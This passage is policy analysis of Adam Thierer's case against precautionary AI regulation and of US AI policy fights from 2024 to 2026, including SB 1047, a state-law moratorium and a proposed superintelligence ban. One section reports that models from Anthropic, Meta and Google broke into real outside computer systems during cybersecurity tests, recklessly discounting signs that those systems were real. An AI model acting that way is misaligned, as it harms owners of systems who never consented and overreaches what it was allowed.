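Thierer answered in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written with the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). The paper collects examples of extreme rhetoric, such as an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted to shut down all large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. It also describes the incentives behind the alarm. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to work against "rogue AI". Companies could also advertise the power of their products by warning about it.

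Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that calling the reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless. But they identify a technopanic by how people argue and what they demand, citing signs such as religious language, allusions to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. As with Marwick's account of MySpace, one has to measure the danger separately. The marketing explanation also fits Altman better than Bengio, a university researcher. Some experts in the paper thought that companies were exaggerating what their systems could do, which now looks mistaken. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that by April 2026, engineers at some leading laboratories were reporting that AI wrote a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems.

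The paper's best evidence is Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec's interviews with early signers of the March letter. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and one, Moshe Vardi, disagreed with "almost every line". A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that experts expect extinction. The same objection does not apply to the May statement, because its only sentence is about extinction.

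According to the paper, panic pushes politicians toward rules that stifle useful innovation. It counts more than 90 state AI bills by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024, with almost 100 more in Congress. The two state figures come from different trackers, and most bills never become law. ChatGPT's rapid spread would have led to many bills even without any talk of extinction. The paper's own examples of government action mostly concern other worries. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed licensing for generative AI, cited privacy, children and foreign adversaries. The State Department did receive a report that recommended outlawing models above a certain level of computing power, but it had commissioned the report in November 2022, before the letters appeared.

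As an example of past overreaction, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government controlled the major weapons of war. No such government formed, and humanity survived. They credit mostly peaceful, voluntary management of the weapons, but this explanation leaves out a great deal of law. Thierer himself had noted in 2022 that governments impose comprehensive restrictions on certain weapons. Survival is also weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to conclude that Russell was right.

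### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

The same difficulty affects the whole case for trial and error. In the 2014 book, Thierer praised Thomas Edison's 10,000 failed light bulbs and quoted the writer Virginia Postrel, who called mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Edison could make another bulb after each failure, but there is no second trial after a mistake that kills everyone or permanently takes away people's power to respond. Bengio made this point about AI when he said "we may have one chance, and that's it", which the technopanic paper quotes as an example of escalating rhetoric.

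One can accept this objection and still agree with Thierer about most of the internet. Read and colleagues, whose paper LSE's *Risky Business* summarizes, would let the precautionary principle decide an issue only when the harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. They would leave local risks to other methods. Under this rule, the principle would clearly not block Gmail or delivery drones.

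Thierer could reply that a dangerous AI system would probably cause smaller accidents first, which would give developers time to learn. That may happen, but only if the small failures resemble the large one and come early enough, and if somebody has the authority to act on them.

His main answer is an exception for catastrophes. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he said there are stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His wording has varied. The 2016 edition leaves probability out of the main text but puts "highly probable" at the top of an accompanying table. The 2022 essay joins the conditions with "or". Read strictly, "or" would allow precaution against the use of ladders, since a fall is tangible and immediate, while "and" would exclude an improbable catastrophe, however large.

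The strict version does not fit Thierer's example of uranium. In 2013 he accepted a ban on unrestricted private use because such use *could* lead to catastrophic loss of life. Yet most private owners would probably never build a bomb. He could argue that some disaster becomes likely with enough owners, but he did not make the ban depend on that calculation. The 2016 edition also borrows the term "anti-catastrophe principle" from Sunstein, who had designed it for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, and a requirement of high probability would exclude those dangers.

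Suppose a new technology has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 5,000 units, and delaying it would remove the risk but lose 10 units. The expected loss from going ahead is 50, so delay is the better choice. The exception permits the technology anyway, because a 1 percent chance is not "highly probable". At 0.1 percent the expected loss falls to 5, and both the comparison of losses and the exception favor going ahead. They start to disagree above 0.2 percent, the point at which the expected loss equals the loss from delay. If "highly probable" means more likely than not, the exception would permit the technology even at a 40 percent chance, when the expected loss is 2,000.

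This also puts the exception at odds with the benefit-cost analysis Thierer recommends for deciding when precaution makes sense. A regulator can demand evidence that a danger is credible without demanding that it be probable. That answers the best defense of his probability requirement, which is that anyone can invent a small chance of an enormous disaster, and such guesses could block everything.

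Liability would not solve this problem either. If the company in the example has assets of 100 units, it can lose no more than that in court. A 1 percent chance of losing 100 units costs it 1 unit on average, so it has no financial reason to accept a delay that costs it 10, even though society's expected loss is still 50.

### The costs of caution

Thierer's strongest reply is that delay can do far more harm than its supporters assume. In the interview, he called nuclear power "the ultimate example" and said that precaution had regulated it "out of existence". That exaggerates, since reactors still generate nearly a fifth of American electricity, but the harm has been great. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with him about AI, think that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulation had not made nuclear energy so expensive.

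In the invented example, a delay that caused a loss of 60 units instead of 10 would be a mistake even at a 1 percent risk. The nuclear case is therefore a good reason to estimate the losses from delay carefully, but it doesn't test the irreversibility objection well, because after a reactor accident there are still people who can study it and build a safer reactor.

The argument about rival countries fits into the same calculation. At a 1 percent risk, if a pause in one country removed only a tenth of the risk because others carried on, it would save 5 units and lose 10. It would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. Whether an AI pause could do that depends on how far ahead the country is and whether others would follow, and the 2023 study's general claim about adversaries is not enough to answer either question.

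Some precautions could also be catastrophic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that preventing disaster might require mass surveillance, possibly with cameras worn around the neck. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues object that this would accept one existential risk, global authoritarian control, to avoid another. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's idea, but they admit that most researchers who worry about extinction do not go so far. Licensing the largest AI systems, for example, may be bad policy, but it need not lead to totalitarian rule.

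### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI offer a way to act on uncertain risks without stopping development. They criticize permissionless innovation, and Thierer by name, because they think its appeal usually depends on doubts about how powerful AI will become. As a counterexample, they say that nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely. Thierer exempts such weapons from his default, so the example does not refute him, but it does show that his exception could apply to AI if AI acquired comparable military uses.

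Winter and Bullock also reject a strict precautionary principle, and they share Thierer's doubts about rules that try to predict technology. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They disagree with him about timing, arguing that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) recommends reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and reforms to how governments hire and contract AI specialists.

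The invented example shows why information can be worth so much. Suppose a test costing 1 unit could reveal in advance whether the technology would cause the disaster. The government would pay for the test every time but would delay the technology only in the 1 percent of cases where delay was needed, which adds 0.1 on average. The average total would be 1.1, compared with 10 for always delaying and 50 for always going ahead. Real tests of AI systems are much less reliable, and a false reassurance could be disastrous, but even an imperfect test may be worth 1 unit.

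Some of this is compatible with Thierer's approach, since his book prefers transparency rules to stricter ones when regulation is necessary. He would probably object that officials who gain new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock takes this worry seriously, comparing the plan to handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails", and he admits that he cannot rule out abuse.

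## 2024 to 2026: the argument in American fights over AI law

By May 2024, more than 700 AI bills were before Congress and state legislatures. Thierer thought many of them rested on the fear-based reasoning he had criticized since the MySpace scare, and he proposed a law to hold them back.

### Bills in Hawaii and California

A 2024 Hawaii bill adopted the precautionary principle by name. It would have created a state office to decide when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the main clause, which requires regulation of any "substantial possible risk", even if the evidence is speculative, and requires developers to provide "affirmative proof of safety". Much of this wording matches the definition Sunstein gave of the principle's strong version in order to criticize it.

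Reason answered with Wildavsky's argument against trial without error, which is a fair reply to a bill that puts the burden of proof on developers. But the magazine also described the precautionary principle as a demand for proof that a product will "never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", and the Hawaii bill required less than that. It covered only substantial risks and mentioned a balance with innovation, so the office could have set a standard that companies could meet.

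California's SB 1047 was the more important bill because many leading AI companies are based in the state. It covered the most capable and expensive models, known as "frontier" models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster such as mass casualties. Thierer objected to the sweeping powers of a proposed Frontier Model Division, and Reason objected to criminal penalties for developers. Legislators removed both before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

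SB 1047 restricted developers before any harm had occurred, so it was anticipatory regulation on Thierer's scale of four responses to risk. It was precautionary in the same sense, but it did not treat new models as guilty until proven innocent, because developers could release them without the state's approval.

A year later California enacted SB 53, one of several significant state AI laws from that autumn (Arroyo 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. Most of these provisions concern transparency, which Thierer counts as resilience. "Precautionary" is a poor description of the law, even though its duties apply before any harm occurs, because it lets companies release what they like as long as they disclose how they manage the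 risks.

Thierer still opposes state rules for frontier models, but for a different reason. He argues that one state's rules impose costs on the whole country, and that state officials lack the expertise and classified information to judge such models. This argument is about which government should regulate, so it would apply to a lenient state law as well as a strict one.

### The learning-period moratorium

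Thierer (2024) set out his alternative on May 29, in an essay he attached to congressional testimony the following week. He proposed that Congress pause new AI-specific rules while experience accumulated. The moratorium would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and it would preempt, or override, state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply to AI, and states would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer did not say how long the pause should last.

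In April 2025, Thierer sent a House working group comments titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He presented the moratorium as a second choice because he would have preferred Congress to preempt state rules outright, but doubted that it could agree on a national policy. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and he cited SB 1047 as an example of such regulation.

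He argued that a pause would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and would let policymakers find out which problems deserve regulation by "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". A moratorium on state laws works against the second aim, because it also stops states from testing policies. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, observed that it is hard to think of a better way to learn than running 50 experiments at once. Wildavsky's case for trial and error also applies to laws, since a bad state law is usually a survivable mistake that legislators can repeal.

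Thierer answered this objection in testimony in September 2025, saying that states stop being laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rules for everybody. This answer works well for a law like SB 1047, which a company could hardly obey in California alone, but less well for laws on how people use AI within a state, such as New Hampshire's ban on AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. Lichfield found that most state AI laws regulate use, and he supported a moratorium only on rules for developers.

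It is also unclear how long a pause would last. Thierer's two main precedents are the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the first permanent in 2016, and by his account the second expires in 2028, after 24 years. An industry that has grown up under a pause has good reason to lobby for an extension.

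### The ten-year version in Congress

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Policy analysis*, for an association of privacy professionals, that an exception protected laws that treat AI and other technology alike. A state could still have punished discrimination in hiring, for example, but could not have enforced a special rule for hiring algorithms.

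Thierer supported the provision in House testimony that month and said existing law already covered the harms people feared. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, predicted a "decade-long regulatory vacuum", because Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate the internet and social media. Both could be partly right. A law against racial discrimination still applies when an employer uses an algorithm, but nobody can know in advance whether old laws will cover every new use of AI.

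The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium because the bill also dealt with taxes and immigration. In the Senate, a five-year compromise failed to win enough support, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts. That margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the provision's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed, but the result still indicates that the proposal lacked wide support.

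### Was Thierer's proposal the template?

The best evidence that the House moratorium drew on Thierer's proposal comes from a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, days before the House text appeared. Cruz asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and three other executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation. Altman said he was not sure what that meant. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Cruz had "adopted R Street's language", and Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traced the idea to Thierer's essay of May 2024. Lichfield also credited him, as did AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), a friendly article from another Washington think tank. Thierer had also sent his comments to the committee that wrote the provision, about five weeks before it released the text.

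So Thierer very probably supplied the idea and the phrase, but it is less clear that he supplied the design. The House version would have lasted ten years, applied only to states, and stopped them from enforcing existing AI laws. Thierer's original proposal had no fixed length, also restrained federal regulators, and concerned new rules. None of these accounts cites a draft, an email or a committee member's statement that connects his text with the bill's.

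Cruz also used Thierer's example of the internet tax law, but this is weaker evidence because supporters of light regulation often cite it. Cruz said Congress had enacted a ten-year moratorium in 1998, but the original period was three years, so the precedent supports a short pause better than the one in the bill. The preferred length in AEI's article was five years, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted two to four.

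The evidence suggests that the next federal measure came from someone other than Thierer. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list. It also called for a law to preempt conflicting state rules, with exceptions for child safety and most rules on data centers.

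In *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the Center for American Progress traces the order's main legal argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Thierer had made the same argument in September 2025, but he cited that firm's work for it. The order also repeats his complaint about a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, though by then industry groups, governors and members of Congress were using it too. A 2020 budget office memo that Thierer quotes had already told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" to AI, so Trump's officials did not need to learn their distrust of precaution from him.

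The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* welcomed the order as a stopgap until Congress acted, but warned that federal agencies should not use it to take powers Congress had not given them. Six months later, the Commerce Department gave Thierer reason to worry about federal overreach.

### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company withdrew both models from all customers. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that Amazon had raised the concern, which involved the model's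 hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disputed that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

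Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, condemned the order within two days. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026), they wrote that no company had done more than Anthropic to "whip up a panic" about frontier models. But they objected that a few officials had removed a popular product for secret reasons, and predicted that companies would delay new models for fear of the same treatment. They asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

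The order formally required a license, which Thierer classes as anticipatory regulation, but in practice it was a temporary prohibition. It was precautionary because the government acted on what might happen and left Anthropic to win permission to resume. It is a better example of his 2013 warning than most of the cases in the 2013 article, which ended without any new rule. The order is hard to judge, however, because of the government's secrecy. If officials had evidence of an imminent attack on a hospital or power grid, it might have met even Thierer's strict exception for catastrophes, but if they had found only an ordinary software flaw, a repair would have been enough.

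Thierer had earlier asked Congress to stop regulating. Most of his shift toward a larger federal role came before his request for federal legislation. In his September 2025 testimony, he had already said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. This went further than his 2024 essay, which stressed existing law and the dangers of new regulators. He has consistently opposed licenses and wanted Washington, rather than the states, to set the rules.

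He and Chilson left open what the standards would require. If companies had to meet them before releasing a model, the framework would be anticipatory regulation, which Thierer accepts only in limited circumstances, and he would need to explain why frontier AI qualifies. If the standards were voluntary, they would do little about a company that ignored them. Either kind could still be better than the June order, because a company would know the rules in advance. Thierer's scale ranks measures by how much they restrict, so it does not reflect this advantage.

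### Regulated industries

Thierer's testimony also gives his opponents some of their best examples. To show that Congress can preempt state laws, he cited aviation, railroads and medical devices, which all have extensive federal safety rules. A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and many high-risk devices need approval before sale, yet both industries have prospered. Lichfield similarly argued that speed limits help the auto industry by making driving safer.

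Thierer's aviation example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, ended government control of airline fares and routes but left safety certification in place. The R Street Institute complains that the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA overregulate AI and autonomous systems, and even a thriving industry might have grown faster with fewer rules. So these examples do not prove that the benefits of advance approval outweigh its drawbacks. They do show that an industry can thrive under it, at least where regulators know what to test for. Tests of AI are much less mature than tests of aircraft.

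Thierer uses Europe as his counterexample, arguing that its "regulate-first" approach devastated its digital economy. Europe has far fewer large technology companies than the United States, but it also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, so a simple comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to regulation.

### Models that entered real systems

In his 2024 essay, Thierer complained that legislators were basing proposals on "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". Events in 2026 made part of that complaint outdated. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September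 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

The risk that an AI system might break into a stranger's computers without its developer intending it is no longer hypothetical. Unlike Wildavsky's pioneers, the owners of those computers had not agreed to take part in a test. Under Thierer's own four-step method, this is a reason to ask first whether existing law on computer intrusion and negligence is enough, and then whether companies need rules for isolating their tests.

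The incidents do not show that AI is about to overthrow governments, and they offer some support for trial and error, since developers discovered a serious fault before it led to a catastrophe and could improve their procedures. Whether developers learn enough depends partly on disclosure, because a company can learn from a rival's accident only if it hears about it. A law like SB 53, which requires reports of serious incidents, can therefore promote the learning Thierer wants.

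The models did this during testing, so a rule that applied only at public release might have applied too late. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already suggested in Axios that assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the public can use them. She also wanted outside audits, legal liability and a technically capable agency, and she called the frontier laws in New York, California and Illinois a good first step. Thierer would preempt those laws, but in 2025 he proposed something close to a capable federal body.

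### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. Common Dreams described it as a response to the security lapses at AI companies. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines two kinds of superintelligence. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban the development and deployment of both kinds, and would stop work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

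In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman objected to the act's prison sentences of up to 20 years, its pause with no fixed end, and its cabinet department to monitor and control AI. To show the money at stake, they cited a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. ITIF (2026), the think tank whose "innovation principle" resembles Thierer's default, granted that advanced AI raises real questions but called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive patients of medical breakthroughs.

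Thierer and Thielman also saw a contradiction in Sanders's proposals, because he wanted to fund public programs from AI companies' profits while restricting what the companies could build. These goals are in tension, but a government can tax existing products and still prohibit more dangerous ones. The breadth of the first definition is a bigger problem. AI systems already match skilled people at many tasks, and the summary sets no clear threshold for a "broad" range, so the ban could cover useful systems that threaten nobody. Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

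This measure fits Thierer's description of precaution better than any other in these fights. The ban is stricter than the Wingspread Statement, because a developer could not lift it by proving a system safe. The pause is milder, since it would end once the regulator was ready.

That leaves open whether the ban is wrong, because Thierer accepts prohibition for private use of uranium. The harm from a system able to disempower humanity would be irreversible and catastrophic, as parts of his catastrophe exception require. The dispute is over how probable such a system is, how probable it must be to justify a ban, and whether a ban in one country would prevent it. Sanders and Casar wanted international agreements because one country's ban might not be enough. The economic cost matters, but $10.3 trillion is the total projected investment, and the bill would not necessarily eliminate all of it.

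### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the vote, that Democrats would spend more effort on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House, and would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He therefore expected states to keep adding rules, especially on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin regulating robots. He thought small companies would suffer most and the future of open-source AI was in doubt.

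Juan Londono of the Cato Institute was more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he argued that a strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which gave legislators a reason to write a lighter one. The veto does not protect companies from the executive branch, as Anthropic found in June. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban, according to Newsweek (December 2026). Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.
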